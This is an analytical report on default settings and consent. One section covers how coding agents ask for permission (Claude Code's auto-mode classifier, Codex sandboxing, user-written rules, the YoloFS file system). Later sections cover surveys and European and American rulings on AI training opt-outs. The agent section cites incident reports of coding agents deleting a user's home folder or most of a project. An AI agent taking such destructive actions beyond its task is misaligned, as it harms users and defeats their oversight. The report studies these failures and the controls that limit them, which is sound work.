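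The experiment with testers is still good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands when approving them one at a time. It also shows that the classifier catches most of the obvious ones. It is much less certain whether auto mode has reduced harm in practice, because the flagged sessions aren't enough to determine that.

### Who the new default moves

In its earlier post, Anthropic said auto mode was meant mainly for people who would otherwise skip permission checks. It called the mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

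The new default automatically moves only users who had never chosen a mode and were still in Manual, because it doesn't override a saved mode, even bypass. Many of these users were probably approving prompts without much review and are safer with a classifier. But the group also includes people who reviewed prompts carefully, and they may not be safer.

A user who notices the change can return to Manual mode for the session by pressing Shift+Tab once. To keep Manual mode permanently in the terminal, they have to edit a settings file. Both steps are easy for a programmer, but Manual mode's prompts for shell commands include an option to switch to auto mode. Anthropic's documentation describes no similar invitation to return to Manual, apart from a link in the one-time notice about the new default.

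The most useful missing figure is the share of users who have gone back to Manual mode since August. Anthropic could also ask those who stayed in auto mode whether they knew the default had changed, since some may not have noticed.

### What accidents and interviews add

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. In 158, the agent caused confirmed harm, such as deleting a user's home folder. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

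Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and uninformative prompts to 31. A prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. This lack of detail could help explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly with planted commands even at the start of a session, though Anthropic describes those commands as clearly dangerous.

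The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. The similarity doesn't show that automatic approval adds no risk, because the reports cover 13 different agents over two years, and people who post about an accident don't always mention their settings. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without an accident, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm for either kind of approval.

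An independent study supports the idea that people pay less attention over time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

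The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read. Still, 76.6% said they pay more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, which is a reasonable way to save effort. If most programmers do this, they may be able to approve routine requests quickly without also approving dangerous ones. But Anthropic's experiment suggests that this selective attention often fails, at least among paid testers with nothing to lose.

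Another 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. Auto mode is a poor default for those people even if it is safer on average, unless they would change their minds after seeing how few dangerous commands reviewers catch.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Permission rules let people decide once instead of answering every prompt. Yan (2026) tested them in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant for a day as it took 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

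One group approved every action. A second group used a model that allowed some actions and prompted them about the others. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, each time | 59.6% | 18.0 |
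| A model, which asked about some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The rules cut the number of prompts but blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Most participants had not used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were prompted about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

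Choosing "ask" can be sensible for someone who doesn't know what requests will come. But in the private information category, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without interfering with the assigned tasks. Yan can't say why this group approved more than the others. Perhaps having written rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

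The group that reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. However, the studies measured different things. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that gave the amount, recipient or data involved, and more than a third of the requests went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many ordinary ones. Some of Yan's unrequested actions were also harmless or even welcome. For example, 88% of the group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

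Still, given this contrast, Anthropic could fairly easily run an experiment that shows some testers the usual command and others a plain sentence about what the command would delete, publish or change. If the second group did much better, the problem would lie partly in the wording of Claude Code's prompts, and Anthropic could improve the prompts instead of removing them.

Rules can also outlast the reason for making them. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, who turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. Claude Code now sets aside users' broadest "allow" rules while auto mode is on, because those rules would let commands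 skip the classifier.

### Asking less by limiting what the agent can reach

Wang and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a task, but the products differ in how often they need to ask. Codex relies mainly on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program can access. As of June 2026, Codex could by default edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It needed approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Those requests went to the user unless the user had switched on Auto-review, OpenAI's automated reviewer.

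| Agent and default | Editing project files | Editing other files | Running shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, before August 2026 | Asks | Asks | Asks about most |
| Claude Code, since August 2026 | Mostly goes ahead | Classifier reviews | Classifier reviews most |
| Codex, June 2026 | Goes ahead | Asks | Goes ahead inside the sandbox |
| Cursor, as Zhong and colleagues describe it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead inside the sandbox |

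Cursor also uses a sandbox for shell commands and asks the user for approval when a command needs to run outside it. Unlike Codex, it lets the agent's built-in file tools change files outside the project without asking. A programmer who moves from Codex to Cursor and keeps the defaults on both therefore gives the agent wider access, possibly without noticing.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much a sandbox can reduce the need for prompts. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review handled the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those rejections, so the user had to step in only three times. But a sandbox does not protect the files inside it, so an agent can still ruin the project it is working on.

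Making mistakes reversible would help with that. OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode in folders without version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Zhong and colleagues go further with YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Users could review the actual changes to their files instead of guessing what a command would do.

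Undoing changes can't help once an agent has leaked a password. YoloFS therefore still asks by default before an agent reads anything in the user's home folder, where people often keep passwords and keys.

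## Surveys and interviews: what users know, want and do

A company's records can show that a user left a training switch on, but researchers have to ask users whether they knew about it or would rather have had it off.

### How the question changes the answer

The lowest figure for support comes from *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). noyb, a European privacy group, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and 7% of them (10% of men and 4% of women) wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training.

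noyb had a stake in a low number. It was arguing that Meta's training was unlawful, had sent the company a formal demand to stop and was considering a class action. That doesn't make the 7% wrong, but asking whether people want a company to use their data sets a high bar. Few shoppers would say they want a supermarket to record what they buy, though many carry its loyalty card. Some of the other 93% may not mind the training, so it would be a mistake to count them all as people who would refuse.

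DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, including 30% who were very uncomfortable. DuckDuckGo has a stake in the result because it offers Duck.ai, a chatbot service that competes on privacy, and recommends it at the end of the report. PPC Land lists other commercial surveys with similar results, such as 59% and 65%, but warns that their questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

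DuckDuckGo's sampling method is another reason for caution. It matched an online sample to the census by age, gender and region, but that can't correct for other differences, such as how much people worry about privacy. Its margin of error of 2.2 percentage points covers only random sampling error. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) used a panel recruited from a sample of home addresses, which reduces the bias from people choosing to join. Asking a panel like that about training would give a more reliable national figure.

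People seem much calmer in *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 211 British people who used chatbots at least monthly. Respondents rated their concern about ten scenarios, including a company using a person's chat history to train its models.

| Survey | What it asked about training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| noyb | Do you want it? | 7% did |
| DuckDuckGo | Are you comfortable with it? | 58% were not |
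| Malki and colleagues | How concerned are you about it? | 74% were slightly concerned or not at all, and 9% were quite or very concerned |

Britons may simply worry less, but the wording could explain much of the gap. The British scenario was about "a user", not the person answering, and said the company would "train and improve" its models. Concern also rose when the scenario described a consequence. When it said that information stays in a model after the original has been deleted, 30% were quite or very concerned. When a company sold insights from health conversations to advertisers, 52% were. Many people who seem relaxed about training may therefore not have thought about where it could lead. (One of the five researchers works at Google, which makes a chatbot itself.)

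### Knowing about training and knowing about the switch

Many users don't know that companies train AI models on their chats. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. In the summer of 2024, most were unaware that companies could use their data for training and that users could opt out. Two years later, 53% of the Americans in DuckDuckGo's survey didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The DuckDuckGo survey included people who don't use chatbots, so the two results don't show whether awareness has grown.

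Malki and colleagues found higher awareness, with 76% of participants saying they had already heard of companies training on chats. But the researchers had explained model training at the start of the survey, and they suspect that participants took it loosely to mean using data to improve an app. Only 29% had known they could opt out. People could therefore learn about AI training from news coverage without learning that they can opt out of it.

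Even people who find the setting may misunderstand it. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock-up of a training setting and asked what turning it off would do. Just over half correctly said that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data anyway. People in the 36% might delay opting out because they believe they can undo the training later.

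Notices don't reach everyone either. In noyb's survey, 27% had not heard of Meta's plans. About 60% of Instagram users did not remember the in-app notification, and a similar share of Facebook users did not remember the email. noyb concludes that Meta made sure fewer than half of users saw a warning, but people also forget notices they have seen. Only 21% of users aged 16 to 30 remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60.

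noyb also estimates that 68.5 million Europeans never heard about the change. That is 25% of Meta's 274 million users in the European Union, not 27%, and it assumes that people elsewhere were as well informed as Germans. The true number could be a good deal higher or lower.

### What users tell each other

Online discussions show some of the confusion in more detail. For *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) collected about 2.5 million posts written between December 2022 and July 2024 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They used a classifier to pick out 30,240 posts about security and privacy, and read 440 closely.

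Some users could not find the training switch because OpenAI had renamed it. One complained that the label used to include "chat history and model training" but now read only "improve the model for everyone", and that none of the guides had been updated. Others worried about losing features and asked whether opting out had kept them from getting voice chat or logging in to the iPhone app. One wondered whether OpenAI had broken scrolling on purpose to punish people who opted out.

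Ali and colleagues compared accounts with training on and off and found no difference in features. But the fear of losing features by opting out had some basis, because ChatGPT's original switch removed saved chat history. One paying customer complained that the tool for running code required keeping history on. Even after a company removes a penalty for opting out, fewer people may opt out for years because they remember the penalty or read old advice about it.

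Later posts contain similar complaints. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI from January 2025 to June 2026. Some users described "horror" at discovering that companies were training on their data. Many said it was hard to opt out because the process was unclear or updates reset their settings.

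Neither study can show how common these problems are. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues selected posts about harm. Users who turned the switch off without trouble also had little reason to write about it.

### Sensitive conversations

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found what they call a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour. Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. On average, respondents also doubted that their chats would stay private.

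This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. Patients tell doctors sensitive things because they want help, which doesn't mean they don't care who sees their records. Participants were also fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (63 on a scale from 0 to 100), but not their email (17). They seem to distinguish between uses that help them and access to everything they have.

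Tran and colleagues then gave each person 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations with an organisation. The scenarios varied at random in who received the chats, for what purpose and whether the user knew. On average, participants rated the scenarios' appropriateness at only 38 out of 100. Ratings were about 4 points lower when nobody had informed the user than when somebody had asked for consent in advance. But participants rated informing users without asking them almost the same as asking. The purpose made no detectable difference, whether it was training AI models, personalising adverts or fighting terrorism.

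At face value, this suggests that people care more about knowing than about being asked for permission, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for consent to training.

The scenarios covered sharing chats with an outside organisation, such as a hospital or a technology company, but not a chatbot company training on its own users' chats. They included a request for consent but not the user's answer. After reading 30 nearly identical paragraphs, some participants had probably stopped noticing the details, which would make every difference look smaller.

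### Why so few people refuse

Fifteen of the 211 people in the survey by Malki and colleagues, or 7.1%, had opted out of training. Possible reasons why the rest had not include not knowing they could, thinking it too much trouble, thinking it pointless, and not much minding.

Ignorance explains a good part of the low opt-out rate. Only 61 of the 211 people had known about the option. If all 15 who opted out were among them, about a quarter of those who knew had used it. (The paper says that 41 of the 61 had not, but its own totals imply 46.) If everyone had known and opted out at the same rate, about 52 would have done so. That is probably too high, because people who care about privacy are more likely to have found the option. Even so, most of those who knew about it had not used it.

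The burden of opting out is harder to measure. Flipping the switch takes little time, but people may expect to lose features or feel that they have to understand training first. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues felt unable to decide about the opt-out without understanding training better. When Hadi Nezhad and colleagues showed ten students the switch, four opted out, though none had looked for it before. Ignorance of the switch and the burden of opting out could each explain this result.

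Resigned users object to training but don't believe that refusing will help, so they have little reason to use an opt-out setting. One of the British participants said that even people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". Fourteen people expressed this sort of cynicism or distrust, though it made some of them more careful about what they typed. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 39% had no trust at all in large AI companies to protect their data.

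Others have weak preferences or are happy to share their data. One Reddit user wrote, "I'd give them all my data to improve the bot if I could!" Among British participants, 9% were quite or very concerned about training, close to the 7% who had opted out. The two groups may barely overlap, so the similar figures don't mean that the people who were concerned had opted out.

About half of the weekly users surveyed by Grosse and Ebert said they removed sensitive details from what they typed, which gives them less reason to opt out. Deleting chats is less reliable protection. It was the most common precaution among the British participants, at 31%, but 43% of all participants thought that deleting their chat history would make the model forget within days what it had learned from them.

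Different evidence would separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | A test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Tell a random half of users that the switch exists | Many more of them opt out |
| Cost | Give half of those who know a one-click switch and a promise that they keep every feature | Many more of them opt out |
| Resignation | Have an outside auditor check that the company honours refusals, and tell half of users | Many more of them opt out |
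| Weak preferences | Do all three | Most people still leave training on |

A cheaper first step towards the third test could be a survey asking people whether they would opt out if they were certain the company would comply. Resigned users should say yes, while people who don't mind should say no.

### A wish that costs nothing

Surveys probably overstate how many people would go to any trouble to refuse AI training on their data. Respondents can tell a researcher they object in a second, without having to find a form or risk losing a feature. They may also have had no opinion until they were asked, and "no" is an easy answer to a question about a large company taking personal data.

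But leaving a switch alone takes no effort either, so keeping the default is no better evidence of what someone wants. Opting out takes a little effort, so it is a more convincing sign of a real objection. Opt-outs still exclude people who object but don't know about the switch or don't trust it.

Surveys are most useful alongside usage data. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they want it to train on their chats, then compare each answer with that user's current setting. Giving those who object a button to turn training off would show how many act on their objection.

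Outside researchers can't see users' settings, but they could ask participants to open the menu and report what they find. This would also check the 7.1% figure, which relies on people correctly remembering what they did. In England, the number of people who say they have opted out of sharing their health records is nearly five times the official figure. If chatbot users make the same mistake, the true refusal rate could be well below 7%.

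## Court and regulator decisions on silence, preselection and consent

In Europe, a company needs a legal basis to train AI on people's conversations or posts. Courts and regulators decide whether keeping a default setting counts as consent, and whether the company needs consent at all. What most users want doesn't determine whether a default is lawful.

### Why a pre-ticked box fails

The leading European case concerns Planet49, a German company whose online lottery showed entrants a pre-ticked box agreeing to advertising cookies. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent. Consent requires a positive action, and nobody can tell from an untouched box whether a person agreed with the text, skipped it or never saw it. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also rules out silence,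 pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as forms of consent.

The court's decision did not depend on how many entrants would have ticked the box themselves. In the survey experiment by Johnson and colleagues, a preselected "yes" to the positively worded question produced almost the same level of agreement as an active choice, but it would still have failed the European test.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. In 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because teenagers' accounts were public by default.

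Article 25's implications for AI training are less clear, because they depend largely on how a company describes its purpose for using the data. A chatbot can answer a question without being trained on the conversation, but a company that lists improving its models as a separate purpose can argue that it needs conversations for that.

### Training without consent

A company can avoid the rule on pre-ticked boxes by relying on a legal basis other than consent. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, including the company's "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people affected must not outweigh it. noyb opposes this basis for AI training but accepts it in other cases, such as a bank's security cameras, which the bank may have good reason to use even though a thief wouldn't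 consent to being filmed.

People can then object under Article 21. Except in direct marketing, this right is narrower than an ordinary opt-out. A person must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue.

A training switch that is on by default, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, could hardly produce valid consent after the Planet49 ruling. It could still serve as a way to object if the company's legal basis were legitimate interests rather than consent, as is usual for AI developers in Europe.

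### Meta's plan to train on public posts

Meta told European users in May 2024 that it would train AI on what they had shared on Facebook and Instagram. noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries, and Meta paused the plan in June after talks with the Irish regulator, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe* (2024). In April 2025, Meta announced that training on adults' public posts would begin on 27 May. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that found Meta's legal case convincing, says the company had by then developed its safeguards, including the right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details.

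noyb wanted Meta to ask for consent instead. It argued that agreement from 10% of users would give Meta enough data to learn European languages. noyb's own survey of German users found less support than that, though more people might have agreed to a clear request.

The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) raised further objections in a letter to Meta. It said Meta had not published its full reasoning for how it weighed its interests against its users', which made the decision hard to challenge. It also said people who posted years ago could not have expected their posts to be used to train AI. Meta appeared to make 27 May a deadline for objecting, although Article 21 allows people to object at any time. People without accounts also seemed to have no way to object when they appeared in someone else's photos.

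Hamburg's data protection authority explains in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that users can object after 27 May, but only to future training. That date was therefore the deadline for anyone who wanted none of their posts used. People without accounts can also object through a form, but it asks for more details and supporting documents.

### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order against Meta. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta was due to start training AI on users' posts. According to *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, a German news report, the court's main reasons were that Meta had a legitimate purpose, could not achieve it by less intrusive means and did not need users' consent. When weighing the two sides' interests, the court also considered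 that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private.

The court and noyb differ most on whether Meta had less intrusive means available. If Meta's purpose is to teach a model European languages, posts from a tenth of its users might be enough. If its purpose is to reflect the full range of what Europeans write, volunteers' posts may be too unrepresentative. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how broadly Meta can define its purpose.

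The ruling followed only a preliminary review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*. The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining personal data from different services. The law firm Loschelder (2025) describes the ruling as final, but it is final only for the urgent application. Another court could still reach a different conclusion after a full trial.

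The court held that Meta could proceed without its users' consent, so the number who left the setting unchanged did not affect the result. The ruling therefore does not show that users agreed to anything.

The Hamburg authority had taken a different view and begun urgent proceedings shortly before the training date to stop Meta from using Germans' data for at least three months, according to press reports cited in Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). On 27 May, however, it published instructions for objecting. noyb complained that regulators who publish such instructions leave users to protect themselves.

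Those instructions show that Meta's objection process is in some ways easier than Article 21 requires. Users don't have to give a reason, and a pop-up or email confirms the objection. In 2024, the form required a reason, although a Wolters Kluwer author found that Meta generally accepted objections within seconds whatever people wrote. Someone with several accounts must object separately for each one unless the accounts are linked. An objection doesn't cover photos of the person on other people's accounts.

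The largest gap concerns chatbots. HmbBfDI says Meta also trains on what people write to its AI assistant and gives them no way to object. If Meta relies on legitimate interests for those conversations too, the lack of a way to object is hard to reconcile with Article 21. The Cologne court's point about public posts doesn't easily apply either, because people usually write to chatbots in private. The Norwegian Consumer Council found that a notice to WhatsApp users said their interactions would not train Meta AI, while the terms linked from the same page allowed it.

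### A change to the GDPR that is not yet law

The EU is considering whether to write the legitimate interests route for AI into the GDPR. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), national governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two still have to negotiate, so any part of the text could change.

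The Council's new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb says in *AI* (2026) that this would make such use lawful almost automatically. Cornelißen argues that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because this balancing test is part of the legal basis. Both agree that the right to object would remain. An opt-out rule for AI training would therefore have stronger legal support, but regulators might still find that a particular company had failed the test.

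The same package would let people refuse cookies with one click and bar a website from asking them again for the same purpose for at least four months. The second rule would limit repeated requests like those that wore down many American bank customers. But the Council also dropped a plan to make websites obey automatic browser signals, which would have let people refuse once for all sites.

### When silence permits copying

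Silence has a more direct effect in copyright law. The EU's exception for text and data mining, which also covers commercial use, lets others copy an online work for this purpose unless its owner has reserved their rights in a machine-readable form. This applies even if the owner has never heard of AI training.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association, in a case that tested what counts as machine-readable. He had offered a picture through a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloads. In 2021, LAION downloaded the picture to check that it matched its caption, then listed the picture's web address and description in a dataset of nearly six billion image-text pairs. In court, Kneschke relied on the agency's prohibition.

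Robert Kneschke lost his appeal against LAION at the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg on 10 December 2025. The judges held that a reservation of rights in plain language was not enough, according to heise online's *AI Training*. HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports a second reason, that LAION could use a separate exception for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out of that exception, so even a machine-readable refusal would not have won Kneschke the case.

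Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard his further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to the AFP report *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the open question was whether an exception justified it. He added that the court would have to send unresolved questions about European law to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected the court to do so. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

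In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU court, took a more flexible view of plain-language refusals in his opinion on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports his view that the mining exception usually covers AI training, that robots.txt is a suitable way to refuse, and that even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

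Szpunar and the Hamburg court may disagree less than they seem to. LAION downloaded the photo in 2021, when software was much worse at interpreting legal prose. A sentence that no crawler could reliably interpret then might be machine-readable today, so the same words could have a different legal effect depending on the date of the copy.

### Whose refusal it is

These cases matter for the platforms that write most of the Czech and Slovak refusals on Lawenda's lists. Shoptet's line in robots.txt has a form that Szpunar accepts. A shop owner who instead writes "please don't train AI on my photos" at the bottom of the page expresses a much clearer wish, but that sentence might not count under the Hamburg ruling. The form requirement therefore favours refusals generated by software over some that people write themselves.

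It is harder to say whether the merchant has refused at all. The power to refuse belongs to the rightholder, and many merchants probably don't know that Shoptet added the line. Kneschke also relied on words that someone else had put on a website, but he lost because of their form and the research exception, so the result didn't depend on whether an agency can refuse for a photographer. Even if an agency can, that might not settle Shoptet's case, because a photographer can read an agency's terms before uploading a picture, whereas Shoptet added its refusal to shops that already existed.

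The law treats the absence of a refusal as permission without requiring proof that anyone meant to agree, so it would be odd to demand proof that a merchant meant to refuse. An AI company could argue that an unread default expresses nobody's wishes. That may be true, but it is often true of the absence of a refusal too. A stronger objection is that the merchant may not own everything on the site, since manufacturers often supply the product photos.

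If the courts decide that a platform cannot refuse on its customers' behalf, most of the Czech refusals Lawenda counted could lose their legal effect even if no files change. If they allow it, a platform could determine the legal position of thousands of shops at once through its choice of template. Szpunar suggests that rightholders can check whether companies respect refusals by reading the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of large models. However, a small shop is unlikely to learn from these summaries whether a company used its pages.

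### California compares the clicks

California generally allows a business to sell or share an adult's personal data until the person opts out, but it limits how difficult the business can make opting out. Under the state's rule on "symmetry in choice", the path to a more private option cannot be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the path to a less private one.

The California Privacy Protection Agency applied the rule to Honda in March 2025. Honda's website allowed advertising cookies by default. Turning them off took two steps (moving a switch, then confirming), while turning everything back on took one click on "Allow All". Honda also asked people for more personal information than it needed to process their opt-outs. It agreed to pay $632,500 to settle these and other alleged violations, so no court tested the agency's reading of the rule.

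The agency compared the effort of refusing with the effort of agreeing again, not with doing nothing, which takes no clicks. The Norwegian Consumer Council did compare refusing with doing nothing when it complained that objecting to Meta's AI training was far more complex than accepting it, since accepting required no action. No opt-out rule could pass that test if it were applied literally, because even the simplest objection form requires some action.

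A company can therefore follow California's approach and still keep most of the effect of its default. ChatGPT's training switch takes about as much effort to turn on as to turn off, but this symmetry doesn't help people who have never seen the switch. The right to opt out of the selling and sharing of personal data may not apply when a company trains its own model on its own users' chats.

### New Mexico puts parents in charge of the defaults

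An American court has gone further and ordered protective defaults for teenagers. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. After a second trial, a judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community as a whole. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), filed on 6 August, requires Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment and to follow certain rules for five years. Some of these rules set defaults, while others are fixed requirements.

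| Rule for users under 18 in New Mexico | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Instagram accounts are private | A parent or guardian must consent, unless the teenager is legally emancipated |
| "Like" counts are hidden | A parent or guardian must give permission |
| No push notifications at night or in school hours, with some exceptions | Nobody |
| At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined | Nobody |
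| No romantic or sexualised conversations with Meta's AI chatbots | Nobody |

The judge had legal reasons to favour defaults. He agreed that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms contributed to harmful use, but declined to restrict them. Such an order could conflict with free speech protections and with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. It would also affect Meta but not its competitors. He considered changing who controls a setting a safer remedy because it left the content alone.

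Much of the order keeps measures that Meta had already adopted or proposed. The parental lock affects 16- and 17-year-olds most, because many of them would no longer be able to change the default private account setting themselves.

The rules apply only to teenagers whom Meta recognises as teenagers. Federal privacy law kept the judge from ordering Meta to collect children's data to check their ages, and he called the remaining age measures "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must also work out which users are in New Mexico. An expert quoted in PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* said it could do this fairly well from internet addresses. DW reports that Meta has said it will appeal. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

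If the order survives, researchers could compare how many 16- and 17-year-olds stay private in New Mexico and in neighbouring states. Any difference would show how much the parental lock adds to the default. The judge ordered twice-yearly public reports on Meta's compliance, but Meta could comply fully without disclosing how many teenagers asked to change a setting or how many parents agreed.

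## When keeping a default amounts to a real choice

Someone who leaves on the setting that lets a chatbot's maker train on their conversations may have thought about it and agreed, or may not know the setting exists. A law can treat both cases the same way, though only the first is a choice. Writers on defaults disagree about how much this difference matters and what would count as a choice.

### Four views of the person who does nothing

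Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue that people's preferences are often unclear or ill-formed, so defaults and other starting points will influence them whatever anyone intends. They conclude that institutions should use this unavoidable influence to make people better off while leaving them free to choose something else. In a later blog post, *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, Sunstein described many of the pair's proposals as a kind of "one-click paternalism" because people can opt out with minimal effort. The aim is for people's lives to go better "by their own lights".

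This is a good defence of a phone's default ringtone, but a weaker defence of a training setting that starts on. Something has to happen when a user makes no choice, but it doesn't have to be training, because the company can wait for an answer. Sunstein and Thaler, like Carroll and colleagues, also assume a benevolent planner, and an AI company that wants the data may not be one. An easy opt-out also helps only the people who know it exists.

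Some people would rather not decide. A diner who asks the waiter to pick a dish has still made a choice, and a waiter who insisted on an answer would be overriding it. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, calls such insistence "choice-requiring paternalism" and says that whether to ask depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* goes further and describes the demand constant questions make on people's attention as itself an intrusion on autonomy.

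By this reasoning, keeping a default can be a real choice to leave the matter to whoever set it. But the diner knows there is a menu. A user who has never heard of the training switch hasn't left the decision to the company, because they don't know there is a decision to make. Delegating also takes some trust. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules* reports on a seminar where Sunstein favoured active choice when people have diverse preferences, like to choose, or distrust whoever sets the default. Users seem to disagree about AI training, and many distrust the companies that set the switch.

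Others hold that only an affirmative act counts as consent, which is also the rule in European privacy law. The best argument for this view is that one person's consent changes what others may do, so they need some sign of it, and silence gives them none. The philosopher Heidi Hurd, quoted in *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024), writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Solove, an American legal scholar, says failing to opt out shows only "inertia and inattention". He cites a survey in which 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out of data sharing. He also points out that a website can easily record whether a customer opened the privacy notice and for how long, but American law doesn't require it to do so.

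People sometimes keep a default deliberately, as one student did in the chatbot study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, so Solove slightly overstates the case.

Solove doesn't think clicking "yes" solves the problem either. In one study he cites, making people click "I agree" beside the terms increased readership by only 1%. A company could grey out the button until users had time to read, but few would wait fifteen to thirty minutes. By another estimate, reading every relevant privacy notice would take more than 200 hours a year. Even reading them all might not be enough. Solove argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people make privacy decisions one at a time, while the harm often comes from pieces of data that different organisations collect over many years.

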